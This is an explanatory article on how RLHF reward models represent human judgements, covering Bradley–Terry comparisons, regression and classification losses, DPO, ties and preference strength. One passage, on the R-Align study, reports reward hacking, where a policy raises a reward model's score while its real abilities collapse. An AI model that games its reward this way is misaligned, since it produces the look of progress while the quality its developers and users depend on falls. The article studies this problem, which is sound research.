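# Modelling human judgement as several tasks at once in reinforcement learning from human feedback

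## What does it mean to treat a human judgement as one task?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number (the reward), and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, and for many goals nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A person can recognise a good result but would struggle to define one in terms of the robot's sensor readings. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with one that a network learns from people's judgements.

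That paper popularised the version of the method now in use, as Casper, Davies and colleagues recount in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The method later became a key part of training large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

### The three steps

RLHF starts with collecting human judgements. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. They typically took three to five seconds per pair, and they could also call the two equally good or decline to compare them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labellers read a Reddit post and choose the better of two summaries. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.

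The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that learns from the judgements to score any segment or text. The model supplies the reward during training because people are too slow to do it themselves, since training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of the system's experience. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

The last step uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions or words, so that the reward model gives its outputs a higher number. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted far from the model they had started with, partly to keep its summaries close to the kind that the reward model had seen in training. People preferred the summaries of their smaller policy to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for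 a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitating reference summaries. In practice, developers often repeat the three steps or run them side by side.

Casper and colleagues write the first two steps in a compact form. Leaving out a term that guards against overfitting, it is

$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \varepsilon_i), \qquad \min_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(\hat r_\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

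Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the person, $x_i$ the item or items shown, $\varepsilon_i$ a random element and $y_i$ the judgement. The reward model is $\hat r_\phi$, with trainable parameters $\phi$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly its outputs fit the judgement. The function $f$ covers everything that happens between seeing the items and giving an answer. Nobody who builds such a system knows $f$, so they make a guess about it when they choose $\ell$. Treating a judgement as one task means basing that guess on a single standard loss, either for classification (predicting which label the person gave) or for regression (predicting a number).

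### A comparison as a choice between two classes

$R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the rewards of two items, $A$ and $B$. A segment's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps, while a text usually gets one reward for the whole. Human judgements are noisy, so a comparison does not reliably show which item has the higher reward. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of pairs.

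The usual remedy is to model the person as someone who perceives rewards through noise. In the form that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the person perceives $\beta R(A) + \varepsilon_A$ and $\beta R(B) + \varepsilon_B$, where the two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent random disturbances, and picks whichever is larger. So $A$ wins whenever $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))$. If the disturbances follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability comes out as

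$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The Elo system in chess is closely related to it and uses the gap between two players' ratings to give the odds that one beats the other. Other noise distributions are possible, and normally distributed noise, for example, gives the older Thurstone model. Gumbel noise has the advantage of a closed formula that is easy to train on.

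The parameter $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person tosses a coin. As $\beta$ grows, the person becomes ever more certain to pick the item with the higher reward. With a reward gap of 2, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives the better item a 73% chance, a $\beta$ of 1 gives it 88%, and a $\beta$ of 3 gives it nearly 100%. Most work silently sets $\beta$ to 1, and there is a reason for this. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities as they were, so comparisons alone can't determine it. Kaufmann and colleagues note that one needs a known reward function to calibrate against, and they cite experiments in which estimating $\beta$ this way improved the learned reward. (The penalty of Stiennon and colleagues also carries a weight that they write as $\beta$. It has nothing to do with rationality.)

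Fitting the reward model now means finding the rewards under which the choices people actually made are most probable. That is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. With $\beta = 1$, and a person who preferred $A$,

$$L_{\text{comparison}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B)\big).$$

This is classification with two classes, "A is better" and "B is better". Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards to an average of zero before training on them.

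According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most preference tuning of language models uses the Bradley–Terry model, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (August 2026) still treats it as the standard pipeline. The method is slightly odd because developers train the network as a classifier but then use the score inside it as a reward for one text at a time, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the Bradley–Terry model involves no claim that human values are literally a single number or follow a logistic curve. The model supplies a workable probability for each comparison, which is what training needs.

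### A rating as a class, a score as a quantity

People can also judge one item at a time, say by giving it 1 to 5 points. A developer who wants to treat the rating as a class lets the network output five numbers $z_1, \dots, z_5$, converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, and applies the cross-entropy loss to the class $y$ that the person chose:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{class}} = -\log q_y.$$

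Reinforcement learning needs one number and the network now gives five, so the five must be reduced to one, for example by taking the expected rating, $\sum_k k\,q_k$. Training in this plain form ignores the order of the ratings, and would run the same if 1 to 5 were relabelled as five colours. Other rating models use the order, including the ordered logit, which divides one hidden quantity into classes by thresholds, and the method of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026).

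The alternative is to take the 4 in "4 out of 5" at face value, as a number, and train the reward model to reproduce it:

$$L_{\text{regression}} = \big(\hat r(x) - y\big)^2.$$

Minimising squared error implicitly models the person too. It is the right procedure if the person reports the true reward plus normally distributed noise, with the same spread for every item. It also assumes the scale is evenly spaced, so that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

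The form of the feedback doesn't determine which loss to use. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method in which people sort actions into a few classes, and the developers then assign each class a number and run a regression. The same choice arises in machine translation. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how to train a reward estimator from scores, or with Bradley–Terry when the judgements are pairwise preferences.

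### Two answers, scored 4 and 2

Suppose a person reads two answers to the same question and rates answer A as 4 out of 5 and answer B as 2 out of 5. All three losses can use these ratings.

To use the comparison loss, the developer first turns the scores into "A is better than B". For example, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) reports a reward model trained on pairs that the researchers had extracted from ratings on a 7-point scale, after discarding every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less. Under that rule, a 4 against a 2 becomes a preference and a 4 against a 3 is discarded. The label keeps only the order of the scores, so a 5 against a 1 would produce the same label as a 4 against a 2.

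The regression loss keeps both numbers and pulls the two rewards towards 4 and 2. Some rewards that a half-trained model might give show how far the two losses can diverge. The figures come from the formulas above, with the squared errors of the two answers added together.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Comparison loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 104 | 102 | 0.127 | 20,000 |
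| 10 | 0 | 0.00005 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.127 | 8 |

Suppose a person scores two answers 4 and 2. If the reward model gives them 104 and 102, the regression loss is very large, but the comparison loss is the same as for 4 and 2. The comparison loss seems closer to what matters here, because adding 100 points to every answer's reward doesn't change what the policy learns. However, the comparison loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so it is lower for rewards of 10 and 0 than for the person's own scores. The regression loss has a definite target for the gap, but it is much lower for rewards of 3 and 3 than for 10 and 0, and equal rewards don't train the policy to favour the answer the person liked more.

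The classification loss doesn't fit into the table because it needs five probabilities for each answer. Suppose the model gives answer A a 50% chance of a 4, 30% of a 5, 10% of a 3, and 5% each of a 2 and a 1. The loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693, and the expected rating is 3.95. If the other 50% all goes to a rating of 1, the loss is still 0.693, but the expected rating drops to 2.5. So two models can have the same loss but give the policy quite different rewards. Answer B adds a separate term, which depends only on the probability the model assigns to B being rated 2. The loss doesn't directly include the fact that A beat B, though a model that gets both ratings right will also get the order right.

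The policy receives one number per answer, whichever loss the developer picks. Lambert describes this as, at best, compressing a reward landscape with many dimensions into a single scalar.

### The claim that people do several things at once

In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, a workshop paper from June 2025, Wu, White and colleagues object to using a single loss. They argue that people combine several strategies when they make a decision, while current RLHF methods often model human reasoning as an isolated task such as classification or regression. On their account, someone who rates a segment picks a category like "good" or "bad" and also gauges how far the segment lies from an inner standard of quality. They therefore train one reward model on a classification loss and a regression loss at once, with learned weights, and present the result as a method that mimics human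 decision-making.

The case for joint training conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that joint training gives a better reward model, which can be tested by training policies on the competing reward models and comparing their performance. The second is that it gives a more accurate model of how people decide, which can only be tested with data about people. Wu and colleagues computed all the ratings in their experiments from reward boundaries they had set by hand, so their tests involved no human judgement, and the method's account of how people rate remains an assumption.

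### Three meanings of "several tasks"

In discussions of how to model human judgement, a "task" is a prediction problem for the reward model. In multi-task reinforcement learning, the word refers to a job for the policy, as when one policy trains a robot arm to open drawers and stack blocks. The number of tasks in one sense need not match the number in the other. A chatbot with a thousand uses may have been trained with a reward model that has one loss and one kind of label. The policies of Wu and colleagues each had a single job, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

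Even for the reward model alone, "several tasks" can mean at least three things.

It can mean applying two losses to the same label. When a person gives a 4, the developer applies both the cross-entropy loss to the class 4 and the squared error to a number derived from it, as Wu and colleagues do. The second loss adds no new information about the person, because both losses use the same rating. It does add an assumption about how the classes are spaced, which may well help a network learn. The technique also works without any human judge. *MultiDepth* (2019) uses it to estimate distances from a single photograph, with regression on the distance and classification as an auxiliary task. That network trained better when the weights of the two losses were learned than when they were equal or set by hand, but this is no reason to think that a mixture of strategies produced the distances. A gain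 from joint training on human ratings could likewise arise because the second loss helps the network learn, not because people mix strategies when they judge.

It can also mean training one reward model on several kinds of label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) combines ratings and preferences by starting a Bradley–Terry model from one already trained by regression on ratings. Other projects in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues mix comparisons with demonstrations and corrections. The extra labels do add information, since a comparison can still show which of two answers a person prefers when both get a 4. But the developer can still treat every label as a noisy report on the same reward by a person who always judges in the same way, so adding more kinds of label need not make the model of that person any richer.

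Finally, it can mean several decision strategies inside the model of the person. A strategy is a procedure for reaching a judgement, like weighing every feature of an answer, or following a single cue such as its length. A simple way to write such a model is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, s),$$

where $s$ runs over the strategies, $P(s \mid x)$ is the chance that the person uses strategy $s$ on item $x$, and $P(y \mid x, s)$ is the chance of judgement $y$ if they do. This is the meaning that the claim about human decision-making needs. Neither a second loss nor a second kind of label supplies it by itself, because neither puts anything into the model that stands for the procedure the person followed. Such a model has no means of predicting how the judgements would change if, say, a tired rater stopped weighing everything and went by length.

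The independence runs the other way too: a model can have more than one procedure in it with a single loss and a single kind of label. Christiano and colleagues came close to this in 2017. They noticed that the plain Bradley–Terry formula makes errors vanish as the reward gap grows, whereas real raters slip at some constant rate even on easy pairs. So they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to

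$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B)\big) + 0.05.$$

However large the gap between the two segments, the better one now wins at most 95% of the time. Answering at random is hardly a strategy, but replacing it with a rule like "choose the longer answer" gives the model two decision strategies. The model is still fitted only to comparisons, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

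## Why do most training pipelines use a single task?

### From video clips to ranked answers

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could use, that took little of their time, and that worked for behaviour people can recognise but can't demonstrate. They asked for comparisons because, in their experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robot tasks, though they published no figures for this.

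They did test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores when neither contains human error. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels. One reward model learned from comparisons between segments, and another learned each segment's exact total reward with a regression loss. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. They thought this was probably because the rewards varied widely in scale, which made the regression harder. In the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. The original case for comparisons therefore rested on an impression about people and on an experiment that used no human labels.

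Comparisons were also quick and cheap to collect. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

The field took time to settle on comparisons. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations and beat an imitation-only baseline on seven of nine games. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* recounts that the first RLHF work on language models had people pick the best of four texts. The summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues then moved to pairs.

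OpenAI's InstructGPT took the same design to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used demonstrations too, to fine-tune the language model from which both the policy and the reward model started. To train the reward model from there, they had labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which was a faster way to collect comparisons. They then broke each ranking into all its pairs, so that four answers gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. For a prompt $x$ with $K$ ranked answers, the loss is

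$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the better answer of each pair and $y_l$ the worse.

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but the eight comparisons between neighbours imply the other 28. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. Ranking nine answers is presumably a different mental task from choosing between two, but the loss represents it as 36 choices between two. The labellers also rated answers from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice. The researchers used those judgements to evaluate the models and trained the reward model only on the comparisons.

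### What comparisons spare the rater and the developer

Other researchers have repeated the claim that comparisons are easier. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* calls them more natural to ask for when people struggle to demonstrate a task or evaluate behaviour directly. This judgement is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of how easy comparisons are.

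The argument about scales is firmer because it follows from the formula. A harsh rater who takes a point off everything gives the same comparisons as a lenient one, so nobody has to train them to agree on what a 4 means. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that the loss also ignores a constant added to the scores of all the answers to a single prompt, so shifts between prompts don't matter either. A regression on ratings has to deal with both kinds of shift.

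The Bradley–Terry loss is simple for developers to use because it is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, and logistic regression is one of the best-understood procedures in statistics. The network is simple too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction, which replaces the word-prediction layer of a trained language model with a layer that outputs a single number. Scoring an answer then takes one pass through the network. The loss also concentrates training on pairs the model gets wrong or only narrowly right, because the gradient with respect to each pair's reward difference has size $1 - \sigma(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l))$. This is 0.88 when the model has a pair the wrong way round by 2 points, but only 0.02 when it has the pair right by 4.

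The single number at the end is also useful for optimisation, which requires a way to compare changes to the policy. If a reward model gave separate numbers for accuracy and tone, someone would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other. Lambert traces the theoretical justification for a single number to the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which states that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a single function whose expected value ranks the gambles as the person does. He also notes that these conditions describe people poorly, because their preferences drift and the way a screen presents the options can change which one they choose.

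### How DPO builds the formula into the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) ties training to comparisons more tightly still. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of the reinforcement learning step, which is to raise the expected reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\lambda$ as the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is

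$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer to $x$, so computing it is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

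The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparison loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. The developer can then train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older procedure, which uses both.

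The cancellation also works for rankings of several answers, but not for a squared error on a single rating, where the unknown $\lambda \log Z(x)$ stays in the loss. A developer who wants DPO's simplicity therefore has a strong reason to collect comparisons, however people form their judgements.

### The defence from order

The best argument for a single task is that it can be good enough even though it may misdescribe how people judge. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model often only has to find the best answer. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as rewards of 1, 2 and 300. So the learned reward $\hat r$ only has to put answers in the same order as the true reward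 $r$, which means $\hat r = h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency.

With a reward model that meets this condition, best-of-N sampling will return the right answer even if the model has the wrong noise distribution, spaces rewards wrongly and does not represent the procedure the rater followed. The argument assumes that a true reward exists, and that raters order two answers correctly more often than not, with fewer mistakes as the gap in true reward grows. If raters systematically prefer the worse answer because it is longer, the learned order will be wrong too.

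Sun and colleagues built a cruder alternative to the Bradley–Terry model to test how much of the model they could do without. They took each answer out of its pair, labelled it "won" or "lost", trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and used the classifier's raw score as the reward. An answer that lost to an excellent one therefore gets the same label as an answer that lost to a poor one.

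The experiments compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using three language models (each before and after fine-tuning) and two of Anthropic's datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models labelled the answers in place of human raters, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each trained reward model then chose the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally chose better, and the Bradley–Terry models did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

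The simulated raters made errors according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the Bradley–Terry reward models assumed the correct model of the rater and the classifiers assumed an incorrect one. The classifiers were still the better reward models when the labels were noisy. Real labels are probably noisy enough for this to matter. The labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs, as expected if each of them independently got about 16% wrong.

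The same experiments also showed a drawback of building the formula into the policy. Reward models learned more when the simulated raters compared answers to different prompts, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. Standard DPO can't use such comparisons because the two answers would have different values of $Z(x)$.

### Where the size of the gap matters

Sun and colleagues tested only best-of-N sampling, partly because training a separate policy for each of 12,000 set-ups would have been impractical. Best-of-N sampling picks the response with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Most RLHF instead trains a policy to raise its expected reward, which also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

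Suppose a poor answer is worth 0, a decent one 6 and an excellent one 10. A cautious policy that always gives decent answers averages 6, and a bold one that gives excellent and poor answers equally often averages 5. If a reward model scores the three answers 0, 4 and 10, it still ranks them correctly, but the cautious policy now averages 4 and the bold one still averages 5, so training favours the bold policy even though it is worse. The error would do no harm if the policy could produce an excellent answer every time, but real policies have limited abilities, and the penalty keeps them near their starting point.

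With the penalty, the odds of the better answer grow exponentially with the reward gap. Under Rafailov and colleagues' formula with $\lambda = 0.5$, a gap of 1 multiplies these odds by about 7, and a gap of 2 by about 55. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that policy training can magnify reward errors that looked minor at the earlier stage. In robot tasks, rewards also add up over time, and Christiano and colleagues noted that their relative size matters there.

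This weakens the defence, because the gaps depend on what is assumed about the rater. If 73% of people agree on one pair of answers and 99% agree on another, the second gap is 4.6 times the first under the Bradley–Terry model, but 3.8 times the first under Thurstone's model, which assumes normally distributed noise. Both models put the answers in the same order, but training with them would produce somewhat different policies.

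The gaps between rewards also affect how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with policy gradient methods, the usual choice, is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the policy currently writes. A reward model can rank those answers correctly and still score them too close together, so the more accurate of two reward models may train the policy more slowly. Which reward model works better can also depend on the policy.

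Accuracy on pairs can reveal little about how well a reward model will work in training. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models were about equally good at picking the better answer on standard tests, but a policy trained with one of them collapsed in general ability, science, coding and instruction-following while its reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises the reward model's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The reward model may have misordered the strange answers that the policy learned to write, so gap sizes need not be the cause.

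### What developers use now

Recent papers such as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still treat the single-task model as the default, but technical reports on particular systems describe more varied approaches.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe from September, scores open-ended answers with a standard reward model, the openly available Bradley–Terry model Skywork-Reward-V2. Reasoning and coding have their own stages of reinforcement learning. The developers describe the reward model's scores as unbounded and noisy. They left out prompts with complex instructions because the model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer had met them.

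Other developers have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), such a model describes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, gives each a helpfulness score, and scores how they rank against each other. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the same approach to every pair of answers that the policy writes for a prompt. These reward models perform two tasks, rating and comparing, but the developers combine the results into a reward for each answer. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a simpler rule that the shopping company Shopee uses for its CompassMax model. Where a reference answer exists, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the generative reward model judges its answer to be at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

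The Nemotron 3 Nano team cites evidence that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to hack. Their advantage seems to depend on size, however. In the benchmarks of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output only a score outperformed generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Generative models also take more computing to run, and *IRPM* (2026) aims to reduce the amount that pairwise ones need during reinforcement learning. Comparing every pair of 16 answers to a prompt takes 120 written judgements, while a standard reward model needs 16 quick passes.

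For some work, developers don't need a model of human judgement because a program can check a mathematical answer against a known solution, or run code to see whether it works. Such checks fail for most real-world tasks, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics. A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, which a language model assesses one by one, but developers usually then combine the criteria into a single reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains.

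The four technical reports show that the standard reward model was still in use in September 2026, and that by then it was one option among several. They can't establish what share of developers use each method, and none of them describes a closed frontier model.

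## What does a single task leave out?

A person who prefers one answer to another usually knows more than the label records. They may find the preferred answer far better or only slightly better, think both answers are poor, or object to a single sentence in the other answer. The rating form captures only some of this, and the developer may then choose a loss function that uses only part of what the rater entered.

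### What each format keeps

The table shows what the common formats record before the developer applies any loss.

| Format | Order | Strength of preference | Absolute quality | Ties | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Yes | No | No | If the rater may answer "equal" | No |
| Comparison with "slightly" or "much" better | Yes | Roughly | No | If the rater may answer "equal" | No |
| Ranking of several answers | Yes | No | No | If the rater may rank answers equal | No |
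| Rating, such as 1 to 7 | Only where the ratings differ | Roughly, if the steps are even | Yes, on the rater's own scale | Yes, though a coarse scale creates some of them | No |

Of these formats, only a rating records whether an answer is good in itself. A comparison gives the same label to a pair of answers that someone would rate 2 and 1 as to a pair they would rate 7 and 6. Ratings are worse than comparisons at showing which answer a person prefers, because someone with a slight preference may still give both answers a 6.

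Ties are common when annotators are allowed to choose them. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators compared pairs of chatbot conversations and called a tie in 22% of their judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Of their 821 judgements, 148 (18%) were ties. The plain Bradley–Terry loss has no class for ties, so developers often drop them before training.

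Discarding ties throws away the most direct evidence that two answers have similar rewards. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and the rater notices only gaps larger than 0.5. The rater calls the first and second equal, and the second and third equal, but prefers the third to the first. Together these judgements place the three answers quite well, but a model trained without ties learns from only the last one. The judgements look contradictory if "equal" means exactly equal. *TrustJudge* (2025), which examines language models used as judges, traces most of their violations of transitivity to ties of this kind.

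### Strength shows up only as disagreement

A comparison carries no strength of its own, so the Bradley–Terry model infers strength from how often people agree. With $\beta = 1$, and a share $p$ of people who prefer $A$, the reward gap is

$$R(A) - R(B) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A majority of 73% implies a gap of 1.0, and a majority of 95% a gap of 2.9.

Suppose one answer corrects a dangerous dose in medical advice, but only 73% of raters prefer it, because the rest miss the error. Another answer corrects an obvious typo, and 95% prefer it. The reward gap for correcting the typo is almost three times the gap for correcting the dose. Policy training widens the difference. At the penalty weight of 0.5 used earlier, the odds of the correct dose rise by a factor of about 7, and those of the corrected typo by a factor of 361. Training can therefore reward a minor improvement that almost all raters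 notice more than a major one that they disagree about.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make a similar point in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. If nearly everyone prefers a corrected spelling, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, the model treats both improvements as equally important. They add that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so the developer can't observe how often people agree.

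With a single label for a pair, the comparison loss by itself would push the gap between the two rewards towards infinity. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that the network prevents this because it has to give similar answers similar rewards, so what it learns from one pair affects others. They tested this on synthetic data with known rewards. The gaps that Bradley–Terry models learned were reliably correlated with the true ones, so comparisons carry some information about strength. However, in the tests where the simulated raters made mistakes, they made more on small gaps. Agreement and strength therefore went together by design, so the results do not cover cases like the dose and the typing mistake.

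Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the policy a developer prefers from comparisons alone. Suppose two policies differ on two prompts, with the first doing better on prompt 1 and the second on prompt 2. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and another about prompt 2, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they supply identical comparisons. Any training method must then choose the same policy for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them. The proof assumes comparisons without noise. Bradley–Terry models avoid this limit by using noise to infer how strong a preference is, but this helps only if people disagree less about the improvements that matter more.

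They propose asking how much a person would pay to replace one answer with the other, then using a regression loss to train the reward gap to match that amount. Five labellers gave such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, without actually paying. In one experiment the policies differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge whole policies directly. Training on the amounts selected the policy they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

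When Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real labels, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often. But when they weighted each pair by the amount people would pay, training on amounts reached 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style, 66.7% to 55.6%. One would expect this pattern if the amounts contain information about importance that the comparisons lack, although the gain from training on amounts is small.

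They also argue against the Bradley–Terry model on the grounds that the amounts do not follow a logistic curve. This evidence seems weaker, because the model assumes logistic noise in the judgement of each pair but makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues tried signs of preference strength that are easier to collect, using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. Their method ranks comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in reward. With agreement among the four people as the sign of strength, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher than Bradley–Terry on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times did not help. Agreement may have worked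 best because the labels people agree on are more reliable. More reliable labels would help a reward model pick the right answer, which is mainly what the benchmark tests, even if agreement does not measure how much an improvement matters.

### Two raters with the same order

Scores have the opposite fault. They record strength, but on a scale that each person uses in their own way.

Suppose two raters both think answer A is slightly better than answer B. The lenient rater scores them 5 and 4, and the harsh one 3 and 2. A reward model trained on these scores with a regression loss does best by predicting the averages, 4 for A and 3 for B. That leaves a total squared error of 4, however good the network is.

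The two answers keep their order in this example because both raters scored both of them. If the harsh rater scores only A and the lenient rater only B, the targets are 3 and 4. The reward model then learns that B is better, although neither rater thinks so.

Developers can reduce this problem by rescaling each labeller's scores to the same average and spread. Whitfill and Slocum, for example, divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. Rescaling works best when all labellers judge a similar mixture of answers. If one labeller got mostly poor answers, rescaling to the same average would remove a real difference in quality along with the labeller's harshness.

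### Ratings against rankings

*Peering Through Preferences*, by Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), tests whether people express the same preferences when they score answers one at a time as when they compare them in pairs. The researchers used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored individual answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the pairs, with the option of calling two answers equal. Four people judged each item, and both groups had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. The researchers combined three of the four judgements, turned the scores into preferences, and found that the two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

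The paper reports that about 60% of preferences are inconsistent between the two formats, but most of these cases involve ties. For 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its preferences were inconsistent for 58% of them, with opposite winners for 8.9%.

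The answers in inconsistent pairs also tended to be closer in quality. People's scores for the two answers differed by 1.28 points on average when the formats favoured opposite answers, compared with 1.58 when both formats favoured the same answer.

Bansal and colleagues asked people to explain their judgements for a subset of 50 instructions. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Both answers broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them said that it turned the task into a riddle while the shorter one was boring. The people who scored each answer separately paid more attention to the rules. They gave the shorter answer 4, 4 and 5, and the longer one 2, 1 and 2.

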